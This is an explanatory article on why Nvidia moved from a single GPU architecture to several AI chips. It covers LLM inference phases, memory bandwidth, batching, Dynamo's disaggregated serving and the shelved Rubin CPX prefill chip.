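# Why Nvidia now sells several kinds of AI chip: from one GPU architecture to GPUs, language processing units and CPUs for agents

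## How language models are served and what limits the hardware

Nvidia is an American company that designs most of the chips that run artificial intelligence. Its main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a programmable chip that does many calculations in parallel. GPUs bring in roughly 80% of the revenue from AI accelerators, the chips that take over work a general-purpose processor would do slowly. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites a projection that Nvidia alone will hold 70–75% of the market through the decade.

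Until 2025 Nvidia told data centre operators that one GPU architecture could do all their AI work. That September it announced a GPU for reading long prompts, but later shelved it. In December it licensed technology from Groq, a startup with a very different kind of chip. In March 2026 it launched a processor based on that technology, together with racks of general-purpose processors for AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps by running code and using software tools.

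Each of these products handles a different part of answering a user's prompt. The case for separate chips depends on how a data centre produces the reply, and much of that work is limited by how fast a chip can fetch numbers from memory.

### Processors and their memory

The central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip in every computer. It has a modest number of powerful cores (Nvidia's Vera CPU has 88), each good at running long sequences of varied instructions with many branches, as in an operating system or a compiler. A GPU is much less suited to such code, but it can run thousands of threads at once and is fast when they do the same arithmetic on different data. It is still programmable, so with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, the same chip can train a model, serve it, render graphics and run a physics simulation.

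A specialised accelerator builds one kind of calculation into the silicon. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), for example, ran neural networks with 29 times the throughput and 80 times the energy efficiency of a CPU, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. But a chip designed for today's models may suit next year's badly, and its maker has to recover the design cost from a single kind of work. Patel and Singh therefore expect specialised chips to beat GPUs where the workload is stable and very large, and GPUs to remain the default elsewhere.

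The headline figure for these chips is usually their arithmetic rate, in operations per second. For serving language models, memory capacity (how much data the chip can keep in its memory) and memory bandwidth (how much of that data it can read per second) matter at least as much. Nvidia lists its Rubin GPU, from the 2026 generation, with 288 gigabytes of memory and 22 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The GPU's arithmetic rate depends on the precision of the numbers it uses. With 8-bit numbers, it is about 17.5 quadrillion operations per second, calculated from Nvidia's specification for a data centre of 40,000 Rubin GPUs. With 4-bit numbers, it is up to 50 quadrillion.

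Dividing the 8-bit rate by the bandwidth shows that a Rubin GPU can do about 800 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A program that does fewer operations per byte than that is memory-bound, meaning the arithmetic units are idle for part of the time, and one that does more is compute-bound.

Whether this imbalance is getting worse depends on which chips and which kind of arithmetic are compared. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, point out that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while bandwidth rose only 17-fold, but language models do not need 64-bit arithmetic. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, says in a blackboard lecture, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, that the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth has been reasonably stable over the last few generations.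 The ratio rises again with Rubin, which has nearly three times the bandwidth of the previous Blackwell generation but 3.5 to 5 times the 4-bit arithmetic rate.

AI chips such as Rubin keep their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits right beside the processor and is made of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. HBM is large and fast, but scarce and increasingly expensive. Ma and Patterson find that its price per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while the price of standard DRAM roughly halved between 2022 and 2025. All memory prices then surged in 2026.

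The alternative is SRAM, memory built into the processor, which is much faster than HBM but takes up far more chip area per bit. The Groq 3 LPU, the processor Nvidia launched in March 2026, has 500 megabytes of SRAM on a die close to the largest a factory can print. Nvidia says its bandwidth is 150 terabytes per second. The LPU therefore has about seven times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, but less than a five-hundredth of the capacity. Groq and Cerebras, a maker of wafer-sized chips, both started with SRAM alone. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon became too large for it, and both companies had to add external DRAM.

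Moving data farther takes more energy as well as more time. Patel and Singh put the energy of a 64-bit read from off-chip DRAM at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. These figures are for an old manufacturing process, so the ratio is more useful than the values.

### From prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, stored in matrices that are arranged in layers. To process a token, the model multiplies the token's numerical representation by one matrix after another. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds about two-thirds of the parameters.

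Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and it starts with prefill (Nvidia's term is the "context phase"). The system processes all the prompt's tokens together, so the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for every token. For a model with 31 billion parameters at one byte each and a prompt of 100,000 tokens, this takes about 6.2 quadrillion operations, because each parameter requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. A Rubin GPU at full speed needs about 0.35 seconds for these operations but only 0.0014 seconds to read the weights. Arithmetic therefore limits the speed of prefill, even more than these figures suggest, because the work in attention grows with the square of the prompt's length.

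Prefill produces the first token of the answer. It also leaves something behind. For every token, each attention layer computes a "key" and a "value" that later tokens will need to consult, and the system stores them so that it never has to compute them again. This store is the KV cache. Its size in bytes is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{KV heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{tokens} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

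where the 2 stands for key and value, and the heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation. Model designers have worked hard to shrink this product. In Meta's older LLaMA-2 7B every head has its own keys and values, and by Patel and Singh's calculation a text of 128,000 tokens would need 69 gigabytes of cache, five times the size of the model's weights. LLaMA-3 70B, a model ten times larger, lets groups of heads share keys and values and gets by with 43 gigabytes.

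In the next phase, decode (Nvidia's "generation phase"), the model writes the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every token, the chip reads the weights and the whole KV cache again, but does only about two operations with each weight. That is far below the 800 operations per byte needed to keep a Rubin GPU busy, so decode is memory-bound.

These labels hold under ordinary conditions but can reverse in extreme cases. In the modeling for *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, prefill becomes sensitive to bandwidth for very short prompts (around 64 tokens) and very long ones, and decode becomes sensitive to arithmetic speed when a chip serves many users at once.

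Because prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs memory bandwidth, operators often run them on different servers and send the KV cache from one to the other. This is called disaggregated serving, and it lets operators use a different kind of chip for each phase.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Recent mixture-of-experts models instead split the feed-forward part of a layer into many experts and send each token through only a few of them. According to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, the smaller mixture-of-experts version of Google's Gemma 4 has 25.2 billion parameters but uses about 3.8 billion per token, choosing eight of 128 experts and adding one that all tokens share. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because any expert might be needed next and the system has to keep them all in memory.

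### How fast one GPU can write

The time for one decode step has a simple lower bound, the larger of a memory time and an arithmetic time:

$$t_{\text{step}} \ge \max\left(\frac{W + B K}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\ \frac{2 N B}{\text{arithmetic rate}}\right)$$

Here $W$ is the number of bytes of weights the chip reads in the step, $K$ is the size of one user's KV cache in bytes, $N$ is the number of parameters active for each token, and $B$ is the batch size, the number of users the chip serves together. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by authors at Google, uses a slightly different version that always adds the time for reading the cache. The two versions give different results only for very large batches.

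Suppose one Rubin GPU runs the same 31-billion-parameter model, a dense one the size of Google's Gemma 4 31B, for a single user whose text is short enough that the cache can be ignored. For each token, the GPU has to read 31 gigabytes of weights. At 22 terabytes per second, this takes about 1.4 milliseconds, which limits output to about 710 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token takes only 3.5 microseconds, so the GPU's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

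There are ways to exceed the 710 limit. Storing the weights in four bits instead of eight halves the reading time, though it may reduce quality. Splitting the model over several GPUs lets them read their shares in parallel, but they then have to combine their partial results repeatedly within every step. With few users, the messages carrying these results are so small that the fixed delay in starting each one matters more than the time needed to send its data. Nvidia warns that the time spent communicating can exceed the time saved.

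The third way is speculative decoding. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those that match its own predictions. Checking several tokens takes barely longer than producing one because the chip reads the weights only once in either case. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the usual yield at about 1.5 to 2 tokens per step. On the GPU above, that would raise the maximum speed to roughly 1,100 to 1,400 tokens per second, before accounting for the time the draft model takes.

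Real systems can fall well short of the bound. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving a single user on four older Nvidia GPUs. With one of the models and a short context, the slow L4 reached 81% of the speed its bandwidth allows, while the H100, with eleven times the bandwidth, reached only 27%. Chen attributes the gap to the time the CPU needs to launch each of the many small programs that make up a step, which doesn't shrink with faster memory. Recording the whole sequence once and replaying it removes that delay, and doing so made the H100 1.26 times faster and the L4 barely faster. That supports the explanation, but the H100 still reached only about a third of the speed its bandwidth allows, so something else must be slowing it too. The test used fairly plain software, and commercial serving systems already use the replay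 technique, but 710 tokens per second is still a ceiling rather than a forecast.

### Serving many users at once

A GPU that spends 1.4 milliseconds reading weights for one user can use them for other users at the same time. This is called batching, and it is why serving language models is affordable. In each step, the chip reads the weights once and produces one new token for every user in the batch. Each user still needs a separate KV cache because each has a different text.

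The table applies the bound to the same model and GPU. It assumes that each user has a text of 8,192 tokens and that the cache takes 100 kilobytes per token, the figure in an exercise in How To Scale Your Model for a model of about this size. (The real Gemma 4 31B should do better, because many of its attention layers look only at recent text.)

| Users in the batch | Shortest step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
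|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 ms | 690 | 690 |
| 8 | 1.7 ms | 590 | 4,700 |
| 32 | 2.6 ms | 385 | 12,300 |
| 128 | 6.2 ms | 160 | 20,700 |
| 256 | 10.9 ms | 91 | 23,400 |

Going from one user to eight multiplies total output nearly sevenfold and slows each user by only 15%. At the bottom of the table, going from 128 users to 256 adds just 13% to total output and slows each user by over 40%. With 256 users, the GPU spends most of each step reading KV caches, which take up 210 gigabytes, compared with 31 gigabytes for the weights. Arithmetic never becomes the limit, as it would take only 0.9 milliseconds per step even with 256 users. The batch couldn't grow much further, because the memory is full at about 310 users.

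Pope says in the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture that serving without batches can cost a thousand times more per token. In this example the factor is 34, because the caches limit the gain from batching. The larger figure makes more sense for mixture-of-experts models with short texts. The users in a batch need different experts, so the chip reads most of the experts but uses each one for only a few tokens. Pope's rule of thumb, which leaves out the cache, is that a GPU needs a batch of about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters before the arithmetic takes as long as the memory reads. For a model that uses an eighth of its parameters per token, that is about 2,400 users.

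Long texts reduce total throughput more than anything else here. An agent's context grows with every step and can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens in a session. At 100,000 tokens, each user in the example needs 10 gigabytes of cache, so 25 users fill the GPU's memory and total throughput falls to about 2,000 tokens per second, a twelfth of the figure in the table's last row.

Every operator therefore has to choose between throughput (the tokens per second of the whole system) and speed per user, which the industry calls interactivity. The throughput-speed frontier, or "Pareto frontier" in Nvidia's presentations, is a curve showing the highest throughput that any batch size and arrangement of chips can reach at each speed. With speed per user on the horizontal axis and throughput on the vertical, the curve starts high on the left, where batches are large and users wait a little longer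 for each token. It slopes down to the right, where the system serves only a few users at a time. Nvidia usually states throughput per megawatt, since data centres often run out of electricity first.

Measured curves have this shape too. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports a May 2026 test that ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. Throughput stayed at about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU while each user received between 13 and 18 tokens per second, and fell as the speed per user rose further.

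The best point on the curve depends on the service. A job that processes a million documents overnight belongs at the far left. Nvidia places coding assistants, voice assistants and interactive agents towards the right. When an agent calls the model hundreds of times in a row, its user has to wait for every call. Running a GPU at the right of the curve is expensive because the chip reads all its weights to serve only a few people, so providers charge more for fast tokens. Memory faster than HBM could also be worth having there, even at a few hundred megabytes per chip.

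## One GPU for every task: Nvidia's approach up to 2025

In 2025 Nvidia advised running one kind of chip along the whole throughput-speed curve. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained why to Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025). A data centre has a fixed amount of power, he argued, and its owner wants to sell cheap tokens to some users and premium ones to others. A chip that is good at only one of these jobs sits idle when customers want the other, and it is hard to move work between chips with different architectures.

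Thompson took this as an argument against the specialised chips that large cloud companies design for themselves. Huang said he had only meant to explain how to plan a data centre, though the two points are much the same.

### The case for a single architecture

Huang defended the programmable GPU at greater length in April 2026, after Nvidia had licensed Groq's technology. In *Jensen Huang*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presented him with the usual argument for Google's TPUs. The argument is that AI consists mostly of predictable matrix multiplications, that a TPU is a large grid of multipliers that does little else, and that a GPU uses chip area for flexibility this work doesn't need.

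Huang replied that matrix multiplication is only part of AI. Researchers keep inventing new forms of attention and new kinds of model, such as hybrids that write some text token by token and refine the rest in several passes. A programmable chip can run all of them. Programmability matters to him because transistors improve by only about 25% a year, so a tenfold gain has to come from changing the algorithm and how the machine computes it.

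His example is the step from Nvidia's Hopper generation to Blackwell. By his figures, the transistors improved by about 75% and energy efficiency rose 50-fold, which leaves a factor of nearly 30 for everything else. Software accounts for only part of that, because Blackwell also added 4-bit arithmetic and joined 72 GPUs in a rack, where a standard Hopper server joins eight. Google has also been able to train leading models, its Gemini series, on TPUs, which are less flexible than GPUs.

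The freedom to change algorithms depends on CUDA. Developers write the inner loops of a model as kernels, small programs that thousands of GPU threads run at once. Nvidia supplies libraries of ready-made kernels, and frameworks such as PyTorch call them, so most researchers never write one. A lab that wants a new attention mechanism writes a new kernel and runs it on the GPUs it already has. Another advantage, according to Huang, is that so many people have used this software that when a program fails, the fault is probably in the developer's own code.

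Owners also benefit when the software improves after they have bought the hardware. According to Nvidia figures reported by StorageReview, racks of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs served DeepSeek-R1 up to 2.7 times faster than the same hardware had six months earlier. New hardware from any maker usually improves quickly in its first months, so this is weaker evidence of CUDA's advantage than it looks.

Nvidia also benefits from its installed base, which Huang puts at several hundred million GPUs across every major cloud, companies' own data centres and robots. Framework developers write for CUDA first because they want their software to run on other people's machines. A startup that hasn't decided where to rent its computers has the same reason to choose CUDA. In the 2025 interview, Huang described a loop in which more machines attract more developers, whose software helps Nvidia sell more machines.

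Patel objected that about 60% of Nvidia's revenue comes from five large cloud companies, which can afford to write their own kernels for any chip. Huang answered that these companies rent most of their GPUs to outside customers, who want CUDA, and that Nvidia's engineers often make an AI lab's software 1.5 to 3 times faster. The first answer is convincing for thousands of small firms but less so for OpenAI or Anthropic, which rent on a huge scale and have strong engineers themselves. With the second, Huang partly admitted that GPUs are hard to use well, and he compared them to Formula 1 cars, which anyone can drive at a hundred miles an hour but few can push to the limit.

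### What was single and what was not

Nvidia had always sold more than GPUs. It had bought the networking company Mellanox, whose technology lets the network do some calculations as data moves between GPUs. It had designed the Grace CPU because a slow CPU leaves expensive GPUs idle. It also sold many GPU models, including the A100, H100, H200 and L series, which differed in size and price.

When Thompson asked in March 2026 whether Groq's chip was the first specialised one to strike Huang as fundamentally different, Huang replied "No, Mellanox" and added that Nvidia was "not a GPU company" (Stratechery, *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, 2026). Nvidia did sell networking chips and CPUs too, but they were there to keep the GPUs busy, and the model itself ran on a programmable GPU in training, prefill and decode. When Patel asked why Nvidia didn't hedge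 with a wafer-sized chip or one without CUDA, Huang said its engineers had simulated such designs and found them worse.

### How Dynamo divides the work

Identical GPUs can still handle different phases of inference. When the same GPUs handle both phases, a long new prompt delays every user who is in the middle of an answer. Serving software can reduce the delay by splitting the prompt into chunks and processing one chunk alongside each decode step, but both phases still have to divide the model among the GPUs in the same way.

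Researchers had therefore proposed giving each phase its own GPUs. Splitwise and DistServe did so in 2024, and Mooncake, a system for serving chatbots, built its design around moving and storing the KV cache. Nvidia turned the idea into a product in March 2025 with Dynamo, open-source software that coordinates many GPUs and leaves the running of the model to existing inference engines such as vLLM. From the description in NVIDIA (2025), a request passes through it roughly like this:

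1. A router compares the prompt with the KV caches already in memory across the data centre. If some GPU holds the cache for the same opening, perhaps from an earlier turn of the conversation, the router favours that GPU unless it is too busy. This saves computing those tokens again.
2. A planner determines whether to split the request at all, from the time needed to move the cache, the length of the queues and the expected processing time either way.
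3. If it splits the request, a group of prefill GPUs processes the prompt. Each copy of the model can use few GPUs here, which keeps communication low.
4. A transfer library called NIXL copies the cache to the decode group over NVLink, InfiniBand or Ethernet, whichever is best.
5. The decode GPUs write the rest of the answer. Here it pays to spread the model over more GPUs, because each then has fewer weights to read per token.

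Another component moves idle caches to CPU memory, solid-state drives or networked storage, so a returning user does not have to wait for a full prefill.

Moving the cache is the obvious weak point. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) describes the overhead as significant, and also criticises the rigid division of GPUs into two groups. But the prefill GPUs finish the cache one layer at a time and can send each layer while they compute the next. The transfer then adds little delay as long as

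$$\text{bandwidth per prefill GPU} \ge \frac{\text{size of the KV cache}}{\text{prefill time} \times \text{number of prefill GPUs}}$$

With the 31-billion-parameter model from the previous section, a 100,000-token prompt takes one Rubin GPU about 0.35 seconds of arithmetic and produces a 10-gigabyte cache. The GPU therefore has to send 29 gigabytes, or about 230 gigabits, per second, which a 400-gigabit network card can handle. Longer prompts need less bandwidth because prefill time grows faster than the cache. *Beyond the Buzz*, by Nvidia's researchers Mitra, Borkar and colleagues (2025), also concludes that existing data centre networks are fast enough.

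Dividing the GPUs between prefill and decode is a harder problem, and the best argument for making them all the same. In simulations of DeepSeek-R1, Mitra and colleagues found that 3.5 prefill GPUs for every decode GPU worked well when users accepted slow output, but a ratio of 0.5 was better when they wanted fast output. In a cluster of 90 GPUs, that means 70 on prefill in the first case and 30 in the second. Software can reassign the other 40 to decode if all the GPUs are identical, but they would be idle if prefill chips were a separate product.

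Reassignment also improved performance in a real test. In *A Pragmatic Take on Inference Disaggregation*, Mitra, Borkar and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on H200 GPUs while traffic varied between 5 and 45 requests per second. They measured goodput, the output that arrives within set time limits. Dynamo's planner achieved 1.5 times the goodput of the best fixed division (twice, according to the slide's heading) and eight times that of a badly chosen one.

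### What separation gains on identical GPUs

When Nvidia launched Dynamo, it said the software could serve up to 30 times as many DeepSeek-R1 requests on a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs and more than double Llama 70B's throughput on Hopper GPUs. The first figure was a projection, and the second came from prompts of 3,000 tokens with answers of 50, which is close to the most favourable kind of traffic.

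In September 2025, NVIDIA reported a smaller gain on the MLPerf benchmark, where separating the phases gave nearly 1.5 times the throughput per GPU on Llama 3.1 405B. The test did not isolate the effect of separation, because it compared a rack of 72 connected GPUs with a server of eight, and the rack's better connections would have increased throughput anyway.

*Sangam* (2026), a study of diffusion language models (which refine many tokens over several passes), compared two ways of using the same hardware. Either all eight GPUs did both prefill and decode, or five did prefill and three did decode. On long prompts with little decoding, the slowest 1% of requests spent at least 5.6 seconds in decode with the split and 7.3 seconds without it. On traffic with more decoding, the medians were close, at 2.5 and 2.7 seconds. The split stops the two phases from interfering with each other, but it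 leaves only three GPUs to do all the decoding.

The simulations in *Beyond the Buzz* show the same pattern. Separation helped most with long prompts, short answers and models of more than about 10 billion parameters. A large model needs many GPUs and can be divided among them in many ways, so it gains more when each phase can use its own division. According to the 2026 slides, sharing GPUs is fine for slow, cheap output, and separation helps most at medium speeds. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) reports that separation can do more harm than good when there are only a few servers.

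Studies disagree about whether separating prefill from decode helps when prompts and answers are of similar length. Mitra and colleagues still find a benefit. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026), which simulated a different class of AI chip, finds that separation reduces throughput for every model tested. It reports gains of 1.5 to 1.8 times only when prompts are much longer than answers, and those gains come from a scheme that also splits decode. Length may explain part of the disagreement. The second study fixed answers at 1,000 tokens, while Nvidia's tests included prompts and answers of up to 16,000 tokens each, and attention makes prefill require far more computation at that length.

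Agents' prompts are enormous, but most of each prompt repeats the previous one, so how much prefill an agent needs depends heavily on whether the operator has kept its cache. *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describes coding-agent traffic that SemiAnalysis recorded for a new benchmark. The median input was 140,000 tokens, and at the median the system could in principle reuse 99.2% of the input from the cache. A typical request would then have only about 1,100 new tokens to prefill.

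### What separation left unsolved

A GPU used only for prefill still has all its HBM. In the example above, reading the weights takes under 1% of the Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth, and the weights and one prompt's cache fill only 41 of its 288 gigabytes of HBM.

Measurements on real GPUs support this, though the size of the difference varies widely between models. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) measured how busy the arithmetic units were relative to the memory. This ratio was higher in prefill than in decode for every model, by a factor of 2.7 for one and 141 for another. A prefill chip could therefore use cheaper memory for many models, and Nvidia announced such a chip, the Rubin CPX, in September 2025.

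Decode has the opposite problem when one user wants very fast output. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU. Separating prefill from decode does not prevent this. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* (2026) tested a 72-GPU rack running Dynamo with the two phases separated. Doubling the speed per user from 125 to 250 tokens per second raised the cost of a million tokens 22-fold, from $0.15 to $3.30. At the higher speed, ordinary eight-GPU servers were cheaper than the rack.

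The GPUs spend most of the time here starting and synchronising thousands of separate kernels, so memory bandwidth is not what limits their speed. Eight B200 GPUs can together read 64 terabytes per second, and the model GLM-5 in 4-bit form needs about 21 gigabytes of weights for each token, so the bandwidth would allow about 3,000 tokens per second for a single user. With conventional software and long prompts, the fastest result SemiAnalysis had recorded was 181 tokens per second, even on newer GPUs.

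A program called TileRT avoids much of this by compiling the whole decode phase into one kernel that runs continuously. It reached 340 tokens per second on eight B200s, serving one user at a time. But someone has to build that kernel for each model, and a new attention mechanism can invalidate much of the work. This leaves much less freedom to change algorithms in decode, the phase where GPUs are weakest. The owner can still move the GPUs back to other work.

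Thompson raised this with Huang in March 2026, just after the keynote that introduced the Groq 3 LPU. Thompson said Nvidia had told people a year earlier that Dynamo let its GPUs cover the whole frontier, and was now saying that they didn't quite. Huang insisted that they did, "still better than any system that can do it". He said Groq's chip would extend the frontier only at extremely high speeds per user, with lower throughput, and that coding agents had made such speeds worth paying for.

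He also told Stratechery that the launch of Dynamo should have been a hint, because he was already thinking about how to divide inference among different kinds of hardware. This is hard to reconcile with his warning in May 2025 about fragmented architectures, but it is consistent with Dynamo's design. Dynamo's prefill and decode groups mainly need to exchange a KV cache, and Nvidia designed the transfer library to work across different hardware, so the two groups don't have to use the same chip.

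## Rubin CPX: a chip for reading long prompts, announced and then shelved

Rubin CPX was Nvidia's first chip for a single phase of inference. Nvidia announced it on 9 September 2025 and planned to ship it at the end of 2026. It was a GPU for prefill, the phase in which a model processes the prompt, and ordinary Rubin GPUs were to generate the answers.

NVIDIA (2025) aimed Rubin CPX at coding assistants that read a million tokens of software at once, and at video generation. The chip had built-in video encoders and decoders. Cursor, which makes a code editor, and Runway, which makes video models, were among the companies exploring its use.

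### Why slower memory was enough

Rubin CPX had 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the memory used in gaming graphics cards, instead of HBM. GDDR7 chips sit on the circuit board around the processor, which is cheaper than stacking memory right beside it but gives much less bandwidth. *Another Giant Leap*, SemiAnalysis' study of Rubin CPX (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025), puts the chip's bandwidth at 2 terabytes per second, a tenth of the Rubin GPU's.

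The CPX's headline arithmetic rate was 30 petaFLOPS (quadrillion operations per second) in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format. Excluding multiplications by zero that the chip can skip, the rate was 20 petaFLOPS, compared with 33.3 for a Rubin GPU. The CPX had 60% of the Rubin GPU's arithmetic rate but 10% of its memory bandwidth. It could perform about 10,000 operations in the time it took to read one byte from memory.

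Long prompts can keep such a chip busy. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and needs two operations per token, so each byte of weights requires four operations per token. When the chip processes about 2,500 tokens in one pass, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. With the 31-billion-parameter model from the earlier sections and a prompt of 100,000 tokens, a CPX would need at least 0.31 seconds for the arithmetic and less than 0.01 seconds to read the weights. HBM would shorten only the reading, which the chip can do while it computes.

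Mixture-of-experts models leave a smaller margin. DeepSeek-V3 has 335 gigabytes of weights in 4-bit form but uses only about 37 billion parameters per token, so by the same calculation it needs about 45,000 tokens in a pass. A long document provides that many, but short prompts do only if the software processes many of them together.

The chip also had hardware that, according to NVIDIA, ran attention three times as fast as the Blackwell Ultra generation. Attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so it accounts for most of the computation on very long prompts. Each comparison produces a score, and the chip calculates exponentials to turn the scores into proportions. GPUs do this in separate units from the ones that multiply matrices. As 4-bit arithmetic speeds up the multiplications, the exponentials can become the bottleneck.

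Nvidia also saved on connections. Rubin CPX had no NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, and relied on PCIe, the ordinary connection inside servers, which has about a fourteenth of NVLink's bandwidth. DeepSeek-V3 is too big for one CPX, so several would have to share it. Patel and colleagues propose giving each chip a block of consecutive layers and passing the tokens from one chip to the next. Each chip then sends only about 7 kilobytes per token, so a PCIe link could carry 18 million tokens per second, while four chips in a row could compute about 1.1 million at most. The first token takes longer to arrive, because the prompt has to pass through the chips in turn. Distributing the experts over the chips instead would multiply the traffic by nearly 500, which is too much for PCIe.

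### One rack or two

Nvidia planned two ways of installing the chips. The first was a single rack called Vera Rubin NVL144 CPX, with 18 trays that each held four Rubin GPUs, eight CPX chips and two Vera CPUs, for a total of 72 Rubin GPUs and 144 CPX chips. The 144 in the name refers to the Rubin GPUs, because Nvidia was then counting each GPU's two dies separately. The CPX chips provided over half of the rack's 8 exaFLOPS but only about a sixth of its memory bandwidth.

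Such a rack would have been hard to house because of its power draw. Patel and colleagues estimated this at 370 kilowatts, compared with 190 for a rack without CPX, and TrendForce's *CPX and Rubin Integration* put it near 400. The rack also fixed the ratio of prefill chips to decode chips at two to one. Two CPX chips can do as much arithmetic as 1.2 Rubin GPUs, so this was equivalent to 1.2 prefill GPUs for each decode GPU. In simulations by Mitra and colleagues, the best number ranged from 0.5 to 3.5. Some Rubin GPUs could help when traffic needed more prefill than the CPX chips could manage, but CPX chips would have stood idle when it needed less, because with a tenth of a Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth they would be very slow at decode.

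The second option avoided most of this. It put 144 CPX chips in a rack of their own, connected to the Rubin rack by InfiniBand or Ethernet. A customer could choose how many of these racks to buy, add them later, and place them elsewhere in the building. Dynamo would send the KV caches across the network, as it already did between groups of identical GPUs.

### The savings and the $5 billion

The CPX would cost less than a Rubin GPU partly because it used GDDR7 memory instead of HBM, which had become the most expensive component in Nvidia's GPU packages. Patel and colleagues estimated that GDDR7 cost less than half as much per gigabyte. As the CPX also had less than half as many gigabytes, its memory would cost about a fifth as much as a Rubin GPU's. Without HBM, the chip also wouldn't need the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory on one base. Leaving out NVLink would save about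 $8,000 per GPU, just over a tenth of the owner's total cost per GPU, including the rest of the cluster.

They also calculated that a Rubin GPU running only prefill wastes $0.90 an hour in unused memory bandwidth, or nearly $8,000 a year. The estimate comes from a cost model rather than a working data centre, and it assumes the GPU runs nothing but prefill all year. An operator can recover some of that money by moving GPUs to decode when prefill demand is low, but can't do the same with CPX chips.

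Nvidia itself promised far more in its press release, with $5 billion in token revenue for every $100 million invested. In a technical post, the company described this as a return on investment of 30 to 50 times, with $5 billion as the upper end and only "at scale". But the $5 billion is revenue, not a return, because it doesn't subtract the costs of electricity, staff and developing the model.

The claim is hard to check because the post gives no price per token or time period, but it depends on enormous demand. If the price were $3 per million tokens, $5 billion would be 1.7 quadrillion tokens, or 13 million every second for four years. The claim also depends on the price holding. If CPX made long prompts much cheaper to process, the operators that bought it would compete on price and pass much of the saving on to customers.

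### Why Nvidia pulled it

Patel and colleagues called the announcement a "game changer" and thought only Nvidia's 72-GPU rack had mattered more. They expected AMD, Google and Amazon to need their own prefill chips. Six months later, CPX was missing from both Jensen Huang's keynote and the roadmap slides at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). The slides showed the Groq 3 LPU instead.

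Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for hyperscale and high-performance computing, explained the decision in a press session transcribed in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026). He said Nvidia had "pulled CPX" to concentrate on bringing the LPU to market that year, and that it could take on only so many chips at once. He called CPX "still a good idea" and said Nvidia would think about it more in the next generation. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs*, cites the German site ComputerBase for Buck's remarks and identifies that generation as Feynman, due in 2028. Buck names neither Feynman nor a year in the transcript.

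He also explained why decode came first. A faster prefill chip shortens the wait for the first token, but operators can already shorten it by adding GPUs, including older ones, because prefill is easy to divide among them. Adding GPUs does much less to speed up the tokens after the first, which is what the LPU does. The LPU therefore took CPX's place in Nvidia's schedule, although it speeds up decode and CPX was meant to speed up prefill.

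This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't weaken the economic argument for CPX. Patel and colleagues claimed only that GPUs were an expensive way to do prefill, not that they couldn't do it, and Buck agreed that CPX would lower the cost. But CPX wasn't urgent, because customers without a prefill chip pay somewhat more for a service they can still offer, while a chip for faster decode lets them offer a new one. With engineers for only one of the two, Nvidia had good reason to choose the decode chip, even if the technical case for CPX was sound.

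Others think Nvidia may have shelved Rubin CPX because of demand or memory. Zuhair suggests that customers had moved on from long contexts and now cared more about the time to the first token. That explanation can't be right as it stands, because a prefill chip improves the time to the first token.

Caching is a better argument about demand, though Buck didn't make it. If the operator keeps the caches, a typical request in the coding-agent traffic that SemiAnalysis recorded has only about 1,100 new tokens to prefill. Such short inputs suit CPX less well because, on the 31-billion-parameter model, the chip would spend 7.8 milliseconds reading the weights and only 3.4 milliseconds on arithmetic with them. Software could balance the two times by combining several requests, but the total amount of prefill would still be small.

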